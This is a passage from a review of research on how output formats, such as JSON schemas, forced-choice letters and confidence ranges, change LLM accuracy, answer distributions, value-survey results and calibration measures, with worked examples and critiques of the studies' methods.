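Model size explains little of this disagreement. Requesting the format lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy almost as much as Qwen3-8B's. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one of Verma's 8-billion-parameter models and by 25.3 points in the other. Among Ray's models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose for one of the two largest and fell for the other.

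The effect of a required format on accuracy depends more on the task. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, and so did Lee and colleagues. Asking for JSON raised the model's accuracy by 4.2 points on school word problems and lowered it by 9.1 on competition mathematics. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on the easier problems and by another 6.5 on the harder ones. The prompts and schemas also differed, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

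Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested easy and hard mathematics under more similar conditions, using requests without token-by-token enforcement of a schema. On GSM8K, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of four closed models by at most four points in either direction. On the hardest competition problems, the results were very different:

| Model | Step-by-step prose | Detailed prose | JSON |
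|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed prose prompt asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt, including a restatement of the problem and a check of each step, but let the model write normally. This separates the effect of a long, demanding prompt from the effect of the format. For Haiku, the instructions accounted for 8.0 points of the loss and the format for 28.2.

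Fan argues that a format does harm when a model has little spare capacity for the task. Free-text accuracy is a poor measure of that capacity, since Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate in free text. On problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which suggests that Sonnet had more spare capacity. However, Sonnet may be less immune to format effects than the table suggests. When Fan later ran a similar test, Sonnet's accuracy with the same JSON schema was 60% and 63%, compared with 93% earlier, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service but could not verify this from outside.

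The evidence for frontier models is limited. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% when answering in prose and 91.0% when answering in JSON on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The difference is seven problems and is not statistically significant. Pooling these problems with a set of science questions gives a significant result, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the data.

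Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan considers the small GSM8K differences consistent with this. But the number of null results depends heavily on how many scenarios were hard for the models, so format could still cause large losses elsewhere.

### Room to reason

Schema design explains much of the remaining difference between results. Lee and colleagues found that JSON slightly improved Claude Haiku 4.5's mathematics, whereas Fan found a loss of 36.2 points for the same model. Fan's schema took 1,774 characters to describe and required many nested fields. With a schema of one reasoning field and an answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, no worse than in prose.

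Most of the accuracy Haiku lost with the long schema was due to the limit on output length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the lower limit, and its accuracy stayed at 36% with the higher one, so something other than truncation caused its loss. Fan's explanation is that writing a complicated record and solving the problem compete for the same capacity, but the experiment doesn't show that competition directly.

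A required format can also lower accuracy by leaving no room for reasoning. When Fan asked for a JSON object with only an answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 58.7% when the schema had one reasoning field. GPT-4o mini scored 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, because it generally wrote no reasoning beforehand. Ray's answer-only schema probably lowered accuracy in a similar way. Evaluators should expect the same when they ask for only a letter or number from a model that needs to write out its reasoning.

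Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions. Answers that were right in free text were most likely to become wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly identical whether or not the format was enforced, which supports their view that the models were already responding to the request for a format.

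The task could also explain Verma's Llama result. Verma suggests that some models are "grammar-fragile", but the same Llama model lost no accuracy when the software enforced a schema on its function calls. Its calls were already valid without enforcement, and choosing a function and its arguments takes little written reasoning. The fragility therefore depends on what the model has to write within the grammar.

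### Scoring and stopping

How researchers score invalid replies can change the size or even the direction of a format effect. When Lee and colleagues replaced extraction rules with a grader, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. The rules had missed more correct answers in Markdown than in any other format.

Ray's main result depends on a similar scoring choice. The 19.7% accuracy for requested JSON includes correct answers inside broken records. If only usable records count, accuracy was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it, so enforcement lowers accuracy by 1.0 point instead of 8.7. Counting only usable records suits a program that needs valid input, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can work out would also count correct answers in broken ones.

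*Constrained Decoding* counts a correct answer as wrong if the scorer can't extract it, which favours enforcement. The paper reports that enforcement matches or beats free generation when the prompt and expected format are the same. In one experiment, six Qwen models reasoned freely about the last-letter task, and a second model then extracted the answer from the reasoning. Enforcing a valid answer in the second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in invalid replies, so their measurements would have missed most of this benefit. Their small enforcement loss is therefore compatible with the paper's small gain.

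Enforcement also determines when a reply ends. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) separated this effect from token blocking by having small Qwen3 models choose one of ten software tools or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The models answered with up to 256 tokens, with a stop after the first line, and with the same stop plus an enforced list of the ten tools and "None". For the smallest model with Korean questions, the early stop lowered the share of correct "None" answers by 20.0 points. Enforcing the list restored 19.5 points, so comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a loss of 0.5 points.

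Of the 698 wrong responses that enforcement turned into a correct "None" across all the models, 545 had contained no readable answer before. Enforcement also made models more likely to name a tool. With English questions and one-line replies, it raised the smallest model's correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but reduced its correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5%. An enumerated field with an "unsure" option could have the same problem, because a model may choose "unsure" less often there than it would in prose.

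Lee and colleagues exclude function calling from their conclusions because the constraint there affects which answers are possible as well as how the model writes them. Many of the fields that models fill in during evaluations also affect which answers are possible.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If accuracy drops because the model has to reason inside the format, it can reason in prose first and produce the formatted answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls, one that asked the question without mentioning a format and another that asked the model to convert its answer. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and significantly reduced it in two. The average improvement was 6.8 points, enough to bring most of the open models back to their free-text accuracy.

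The conversion was not always faithful. Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher on science questions after two calls than it had in free text. Copying alone would not raise the score, so the second call must have corrected some answers or made others readable to the scorer. It can also introduce errors. With one LaTeX prompt, the same model's score on logic puzzles was 36.3 points below free text even after two calls. An evaluator who uses this method should keep the prose and check that the record gives the same answer.

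Fan had models reason and then format their answers within a single reply. The hard mathematics scores below come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Prose | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning before JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

Haiku recovered about 80% of the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-4o mini recovered 87%. GPT-4o was more accurate than when it answered in prose, perhaps because the longer prompt organised its work. Haiku's recovery may be partly due to the output limit, since raising that limit alone had helped it about as much.

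The method also helped much smaller models. In a limited test of four of them, Ray measured 40.7% accuracy when the models reasoned before the software enforced the record, 31.5% when the prompt requested JSON, and 26.8% when the software enforced an answer-only schema. Accuracy was 36.5% with a schema that put a short rationale before the answer, so a single call with a reasoning field may recover part of the loss.

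Some models can generate reasoning before their visible reply, a feature called extended thinking. Lee and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from the required format on reasoning tasks, even though the prompt still requested that format. It was less dependable than using two calls, significantly reducing accuracy in 11 of 72 combinations, and it did not help with writing.

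### What an accuracy change does to calibration

A loss of accuracy can worsen calibration even when stated confidence stays the same. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.4% with enforced JSON. They did not ask the model for its confidence, but if it had stated 90% for every answer in both formats, its overconfidence would have risen from 6.0 to 21.6 percentage points.

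The same loss can make a cautious model look better calibrated. If Qwen3-8B had always stated 70%, it would have been underconfident by 14.0 points in free text and overconfident by just 1.6 in JSON. ECE would fall from 0.14 to 0.016, while the Brier score would rise from 0.154 to 0.216. For an answer with stated probability $p$, changing the outcome from right to wrong raises the squared error by

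$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half.

Discrimination could rise or fall, depending on which answers change. If a format mainly turns low-confidence right answers into wrong ones, AUROC may rise. The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed. Lee and colleagues found that about a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong in a structured format. This was far more than the net loss, so many wrong answers must also have become right. Some answers would also switch between right and wrong across two free-text runs.

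In Ray's main experiment, 38.5% of replies were invalid when JSON was requested but not enforced. An evaluator who discarded those replies would calculate calibration on only the remaining questions, but with enforcement, the calculation would include nearly all questions. The two results could differ even if the model gave every question the same answer and confidence in both cases.

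## How format shifts answers when no answer is correct

When a model solves fewer mathematics problems in JSON, the format may have cut its reasoning short, caused scoring errors or changed which answer it tends to give. A request such as "Name a tree" rules out most of these explanations, because it needs no working and oak is no more correct than willow. If a model answers "oak" more often in JSON than in chat, the distribution of its answers has changed without any change in its ability. Accuracy scores may not reflect such changes, because switching from one wrong answer to another leaves the score the same.

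Many evaluation questions, such as those in surveys of a model's values or opinions, have no correct answer, so any shift caused by the format becomes part of the result.

### Surprisal in bits

Parikh measured these shifts in 44 models using surprisal. An answer with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/16 gives 4 bits. The probability comes from the pooled answers of all the other models, so low surprisal means that a model answers much as the others do.

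Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gives the formula for an answer $a$ as

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers from the other models and $n_a$ is how many of those were $a$. $V$ is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

With 44 models and four runs each, a model's answers are compared with up to 172 answers from the other models. Suppose 87 of those are "oak", 75 are "maple" and 10 are "willow", and the model being scored answers "oak", "oak", "willow" and "baobab". Adding one to the count for each of the four distinct answers makes the denominator 176. Each "oak" then scores 1 bit (88/176), "willow" scores 4 bits (11/176) and "baobab" scores 7.46 bits (1/176). The model's mean is 3.36 bits, while a model that always answered "oak" would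 score about 1.

### The same prompts in chat and in JSON

Parikh gave each model 31 prompts, four times each. Thirty asked for a member of a category, such as a tree or a cheese, and the last was "Pick a word." In plain chat, each prompt ended with an instruction to reply with one word only. The JSON version instead requested a record with a single "word" field, but Parikh did not enforce this format. Parikh compared JSON answers only with other JSON answers.

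Mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON. This 0.22-bit drop means the typical answer was about 16% more probable under the other models' answers ($2^{0.22} \approx 1.16$). When asked to "Pick a word", models replied "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% in JSON, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36.

The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 had given unusually varied answers in chat, and its score fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Claude Sonnet 5 already gave mostly popular answers, and its score fell by only 0.05 bits. The change was statistically significant for six of the 44 models individually, all of which moved towards the popular answers. Thirteen models' scores rose, but a score can rise without much change in the model's answers. Llama 4 Maverick's answers changed less than the median model's, but its score rose by 0.56 bits because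 the other models had converged on different answers.

JSON mostly increased the share of answers that were already popular. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the three exceptions had weak favourites in chat. For insects, "ant" led with 43% in chat and "butterfly" with 60% in JSON. The format may have had little to do with that switch, since "butterfly" also overtook "ant" when Parikh repeated the chat prompts with 41 of the models a few months later.

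The narrowing probably doesn't come from providers lowering the sampling temperature for structured requests. That could produce a similar effect, but it would also make each model repeat itself more, and the number of distinct answers per run barely changed, from 0.42 in chat to 0.39 in JSON.

### Stable defaults

Some models repeatedly give an answer that most others don't, such as "gouda" from Claude Fable 5 when asked to name a cheese. Parikh calls these answers stable defaults and found 144 of them in the chat data. Four identical answers are weak evidence of a stable default, because a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it four times in a row in 24% of attempts. So Parikh repeated all 144 cases 20 times in each format. In chat, the median default still appeared 90% of the time. Requesting JSON significantly changed the distribution in 76 cases (53%), and 29% switched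 outright to the most popular answer.

The selection of cases partly explains the direction of these changes. Every case started with an unpopular answer, so a change was likely to lead to a more popular one. JSON also produced new unusual answers. Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in chat but always did in JSON. When asked for a fruit, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both answered "mango" in all 20 chat runs. In JSON, Fable 5 gave "mango" 19 times, while Terra gave "apple" every time. An evaluator who used only chat would have seen no difference between the two models on this question.

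### XML, YAML, CSV and brackets

Parikh also tested XML, YAML (another notation for named fields), CSV (a table written as comma-separated lines) and an answer in square brackets. The averages below include only models that followed the format at least 90% of the time.

| Requested format | Change in mean surprisal | Statistically significant | "Serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | – | 41% |
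| JSON | −0.22 bits | Yes | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | Yes | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | No | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | No | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | Yes | 41% |

The 90% rule prevents formatting errors from looking like variety. One Granite model wrote valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and without the rule its surprisal would have appeared to rise by 1.49 bits.

Parikh attributes most of the narrowing to training for tool use, in which models learn to answer in JSON and XML but mostly just read YAML and CSV. The "Pick a word" results fit this explanation less well, because YAML concentrated the answers as much as JSON did. Parikh suggests that models may also have learned from their general training text that a data record usually holds a standard value. The opposite effect of brackets has no established explanation. Each format had only one prompt wording, so some of these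 differences could come from the wording.

Across the 36 models that supported schema enforcement, mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat and 1.56 when the prompt requested structured output. Enforcing the schema lowered it only slightly more, to 1.53. This schema accepted any string as the word, so the software had few tokens to block once a model had started the record. With a field limited to listed values, the software would block far more tokens, and these results don't show how much that would change the answers. Providers also implemented enforcement differently, so results for individual models are hard to interpret.

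### Lifting the one-word limit

The chat condition in Parikh's comparison also restricted the reply to one word, so it was not free text. The October 2026 version of Parikh's census expanded to 105 models, 96 prompts and eight runs, and included a test without the length instruction. Parikh used the first definite answer in each prose reply.

Most of the strong favourites remained the most common answers without the one-word limit. "Oak" went from 94% to 95% of answers, and "rose" from 93% to 85%. Names were an exception. When asked for a painter in one word, the models answered "Picasso" 59% of the time, but in free text their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. The limit can make models more likely to choose a name that fits it.

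The ranking of the models changed more than their pooled answers did. The rank correlation between their scores with and without the limit was 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Format can therefore affect comparisons between models even when the averages are stable.

Other settings can have larger effects than JSON. For 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, mean surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default reasoning setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning. This difference of 0.56 bits is more than twice the average JSON effect, although the two comparisons used different models and prompts. Wording also affected answers, with "diamond" making up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone".

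### Forced choice in value surveys

Value surveys usually require a model to choose from a list. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, collects conflicting findings on how this forced choice changes the results. The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different things.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They measured answers by the rescaled token probabilities of the option letters, which can differ from a model's written answers. Every model showed a substantial bias in how often it chose the letter A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

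Didenko and colleagues present this as evidence that forced choice flattens preferences. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the order of the options and always made the models choose from them, so their results don't show what the models would have said in prose. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and many were far weaker than current ones.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. On a broader measure of consistency, which included paraphrases and translations, the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, instead found that the cultural preferences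 they measured were highly unstable across presentation formats.

Didenko and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which cultural alignment effects became stronger without fixed answer options. However, in a spot check for the benchmark CDEval, five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 were balanced. Forcing a choice on those questions would record a preference that GPT-4 had not expressed in its free-text replies, but six replies are too few to show how common this is.

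Several benchmarks now include open answers. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) found large differences between models in closed answers, even between models from the same country. It attributes some of the distortion to differences in how models use rating scales, and considers open answers far more representative because their results looked more plausible when compared with human survey scores from 2004. This comparison is weak evidence, since a model's values need not match those of the country where it was built.

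*AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian attitudes, adds open responses to a closed questionnaire. Three graders rate each open reply, and the reply counts as authoritarian only if all three agree that it is. The open version also asks for step-by-step reasoning. Any difference between the two versions could therefore come from the reasoning or the strict scoring rule as well as the answer format.

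Models can answer a questionnaire very differently from how they respond in prose. Didenko and colleagues report that in another benchmark, STONIC, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04, based on 14 values. The tasks differed in content as well as format. On their own benchmark, they found that the ranking of models was largely stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. They used forced choice throughout, so this stability might not extend to prose.

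### When a fixed letter looks like neutrality

Evaluators often correct for letter preferences by counterbalancing, which means placing each option under A in half the runs and under B in the other half. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how this correction can produce a misleading result. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two defensible options, and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma. If $P_i$ is the share of answers that select a particular option in dilemma $i$, their measure of commitment is

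$$E = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,|P_i - 0.5|.$$

A model that always selects the same option scores 1, and a model with no preference scores about 0. A model that always answers B, whatever B stands for, also scores 0 because it selects each option half the time. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with each order of the options, so it appeared perfectly balanced between them.

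Won and colleagues call this position lock. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986 with $E$. The researchers caution that the two measures are mathematically linked, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. Retesting three models with different access settings provides better evidence.

| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
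|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commitment score | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commitment score | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 9 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Commitment score | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 18 of 18 | – | 4 of 18 |

A model choosing letters at random would give the same majority letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas. Sonnet's nine locked dilemmas are therefore not clear evidence of a lock, but Opus's 11 and DeepSeek's 18 are. DeepSeek's original client had restricted its reasoning. Opus's commitment score rose when the researchers switched from the subscription client to the direct API, with reasoning off in both. Even at maximum reasoning effort, Opus reasoned on only 17.6% of the prompts. Won and colleagues claim that either neutrality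 or a fixed letter could have produced the low scores, not that the later scores reveal the models' true values.

The one-letter format can also hide objections to the question. Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 runs through the direct API, sometimes on the grounds that a single letter was too crude for a judgment that depended on the situation. In a separate comparison, adding general instructions written for an AI agent (a system prompt) before the question reduced refusals from 85 to zero. An evaluator who saw only the answers collected with that prompt would not know about the objections.

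Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas beside any commitment score and comparing that share with the chance rate. Where many dilemmas are locked, evaluators should also report commitment on the others. The same problem affects how to interpret the nearly uniform survey answers in the 2023 study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small models tended to give the same letter throughout, so averaging over option orders would make their answers look balanced even if the models had ignored the content.

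### Approve or deny

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found almost no effect of format. It tested whether emotional stories influence eight models' decisions about loan applications, grade appeals and medical priority. In one case, the minimum credit score is 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny the loan. The researchers added either a story of personal hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, and measured the difference in approval rates.

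They then compared JSON with free text in 5,760 runs. The emotional story lowered approvals by 0.5 percentage points in JSON and 0.8 in free text, and the reported difference between formats was −0.2 points. A separate test found a difference of 0.8 points between JSON records with four fields and those with two. Neither result suggests that the structured format protected the models from emotional influence.

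The −0.2 figure measures the story's influence, not the approval rate. If JSON had raised approvals by ten points both with and without the story, this calculation would still give zero. The 95% confidence interval for each format extended about 3.5 points either way. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for their difference extends about five points either way, so a modest format effect remains possible.

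These decisions also had less room to change than the answers to Parikh's prompts. If a format doubles the odds of approval, a probability of 50% rises to 67%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.5%. The decision rules made many answers nearly certain, and the four strongest models in the study agreed with one another 99.7% of the time on average.

However, format can change even an answer that a model gives consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra chose "mango" in every chat run and "apple" in every JSON run. Nothing in that prompt favoured either fruit, whereas the loan prompt supplied a rule and the facts needed to apply it. That difference may explain why format had so little effect on the loan decisions, but Chun and Elkins did not test this directly.

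Chun and Elkins's ambiguous cases would be a better test. In one, a student had completed 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether this was "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to +17.9. They did not report a free-text version of these cases. Comparing approval rates in both formats would show whether the null result also holds when the rules don't settle the answer.

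## The scale on which a model states its confidence

An evaluator who asks a model for a probability must choose a format for it, either a range of numbers or a list of labels. The usual choice is 0 to 100. Dai and Wang tested that choice by asking six models the same questions and changing only the confidence range.

The questions came from MMLU (1,000 items), GSM8K (1,319) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (817). The prompt asked for an answer and then an integer between a lower bound $l$, meaning no confidence at all, and an upper bound $u$, meaning absolute certainty. No software enforced the range. To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each report $c$ to a value between 0 and 1:

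$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}.$$

A report of 80 thus becomes 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.50 on a scale from 60 to 100.

### A few favourite numbers

On the 0 to 100 scale, three values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's reports. No model used more than 28 of the 101 integers.

| Model | Favourite value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
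| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

Every model was overconfident by 10 to 29 percentage points when it reported its most common confidence value. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it reported a confidence of 100, and on 78% of all questions, so a report of 100 was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

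This makes another published figure, Dai and Wang's AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, hard to accept. In 1,000 answers with Gemini's shares, 684 would have a confidence of 100 (540 right, 144 wrong) and 316 a lower one (240 right, 76 wrong). Even if every right answer in the lower group outranked every wrong answer in that group, AUROC would be only 0.57. Repeating the calculation for each dataset and averaging raises the limit only to 0.62. Qwen3-30B's published AUROC is also higher than its shares allow. Gemini's published entropy, a measure of how widely the reports spread, is 0.95 bits, while its shares imply at least 1.3. These conflicts are a reason to be cautious about the finer comparisons between scales.

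Other papers also describe this clustering. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100% and on multiples of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

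Dai and Wang attribute the rounding to how often round numbers occur in training text. They looked at the token probabilities of two open models where the confidence figure begins. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability they examined for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. The preference therefore exists before the software picks a token, although these measurements don't show where it came from. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced GPT-5.2's share of round reports on MMLU only from 94.2% to 88.1%.

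### Measuring metacognition

To judge each scale, Dai and Wang mainly used meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer separates signals from noise. It treats all confidence above a cut-off as high and then compares two shares. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The paper defines

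$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The result is zero when right and wrong answers receive high confidence equally often. Because shares of 0% and 100% would give infinite values, Dai and Wang add 0.5 to each of the four underlying counts.

The invented model from the first section gave 60 answers at 95% confidence, 51 of them right, and 40 at 80%, 28 of them right. A cut-off of 0.9 classes the first group as high confidence and the second as low. With the correction, $H$ is 51.5/80, or 0.644, and $F$ is 9.5/22, or 0.432. Meta-d′ is then 0.54.

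Dai and Wang also report metacognitive efficiency, the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

Normally $d'$ measures performance on the task itself, and a ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. But the paper's formula for $d'$ also uses the confidence given to right and wrong answers, at a different cut-off, so the ratio lacks an independent measure of ability. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that researchers typically apply meta-$d'$ to two-way choices, whereas MMLU has four options and GSM8K asks for a number.

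### Shorter scales, higher floors and odd ranges

The table gives the efficiency ratio on five of the scales, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
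| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 0 to 20 scale did best for all six models and for Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added to this comparison. Across the seven models, the ratio averaged 0.82 on the 0 to 20 scale, 0.76 on 0 to 100 and 0.70 on 0 to 5. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales. The advantage over 0 to 100 was the same at three temperatures for the two models tested, and it persisted for GPT-5.2 under two rewordings of the prompt.

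The size of the gain is less certain. Llama 4 Scout's ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but its meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio suggests that $d'$ fell from about 2.00 to 1.87, so most of the ratio's increase came from the drop in $d'$.

The improvement in calibration depends heavily on how the evaluator groups answers into bins. With ten equally wide bins, moving from a 0–100 to a 0–20 confidence scale lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.115 to 0.082 for Llama 4 Maverick. With the same number of answers in each bin, ECE fell from 0.051 to 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.078 to 0.075 for Llama 4 Maverick.

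A scale from 0 to 20 also gives no extra levels to a model that rounds to the nearest five on a scale from 0 to 100, because both leave it 21 values to choose from. The share of GPT-5.2's reports that were multiples of five fell to 61.3% on the shorter scale. But a report of 19, which isn't a multiple of five, is equivalent to 95 on the longer scale, which is. The lower share is therefore weak evidence of finer judgments.

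Raising the lower bound to 20 made no significant difference. At 40 the ratio fell for most models, and at 60 it fell substantially for all of them. The models' reports clustered near the top of the new range. On the scale from 60 to 100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of the range, or just over one point.

Dai and Wang used unusual ranges to test whether models would still report round numbers. On the ranges 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, between 68.5% and 82.6% of reports were still multiples of five, and the efficiency ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.10. Models did worse on the range 3 to 38, where between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3-30B) of reports fell outside the range, even counting only those that missed it by more than 5% of its width.

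### How the cut-offs treat each scale

Dai and Wang computed meta-d′ with cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 after conversion to the common 0 to 1 range. Their tables give one result per scale without naming the cut-off. Since confidence has to exceed the cut-off to count as high, the lowest qualifying report varies:

| Scale | Cut-off 0.9 | Cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 | 20 |
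| 0–100 | 91 | 96 |
| 40–100 | 95 | 98 |
| 60–100 | 97 | 99 |
| 0–97 | 88 | 93 |

Suppose the invented model still writes the same 95s and 80s when the scale runs from 60 to 100. Conversion turns them into 0.875 and 0.50, so neither exceeds 0.9. The corrected rates become 0.5/80 and 0.5/22, and meta-d′ drops from 0.54 to −0.50, while AUROC stays at 0.61. The negative meta-d′ comes entirely from adding 0.5 to counts of zero.

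Real models also report 100, which counts as high on every scale that includes it, so the effect on them should be smaller. Gemini and Qwen3-30B report 100 most often, yet their efficiency still fell sharply on the 60 to 100 scale, and their reports became more crowded. The cut-off may have exaggerated a real loss, especially for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, which report 95 most often. With a cut-off of 0.9, 95 counts as high on the 0 to 100 scale but low on the 60 to 100 scale. With a cut-off of 0.95, it counts as low on both.

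This problem affects the comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales less. For a model that rounds to the nearest five, 19 out of 20 and 95 out of 100 fall on the same side of either cut-off. The 0–5 and 0–10 scales are at a greater disadvantage because only their top value counts as high. On the 0–10 scale, a model that would have written 95 out of 100 has to choose between 9, which counts as low, and 10, which counts as high.

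Changing the upper bound from 100 to 97 lowered every model's ratio by 0.02, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is a particularly strong anchor. The cut-offs could also explain the drop, because the change moves a report of 90 from low to high at the first cut-off and likewise a report of 95 at the second. AUROC would distinguish between these explanations because it needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang give it only for the 0 to 100 scale.

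### Enforcing a numeric range

If software enforced the range from 3 to 38, it would eliminate out-of-range reports, but the replacements might not reflect the model's confidence. The result would depend partly on how the model's vocabulary splits numbers into tokens. Suppose the model would otherwise report 40. If 40 is a single token, the software blocks it and rescales the probabilities of the valid numbers, perhaps giving 35 or 38. If each digit is a separate token, the software allows the 4, because 4 is a valid report, but then blocks the 0. The recorded report is then 4, which converts to a confidence of 0.03.

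The same could happen with a report of 100 on the scale from 0 to 97. After the model writes 1 and 0, the software blocks the final 0, so a report of complete certainty is recorded as 10. A validity check would accept these replies, and the evaluator would lose the evidence that the model had misinterpreted the scale. Dai and Wang's prompt-only design preserved that evidence.

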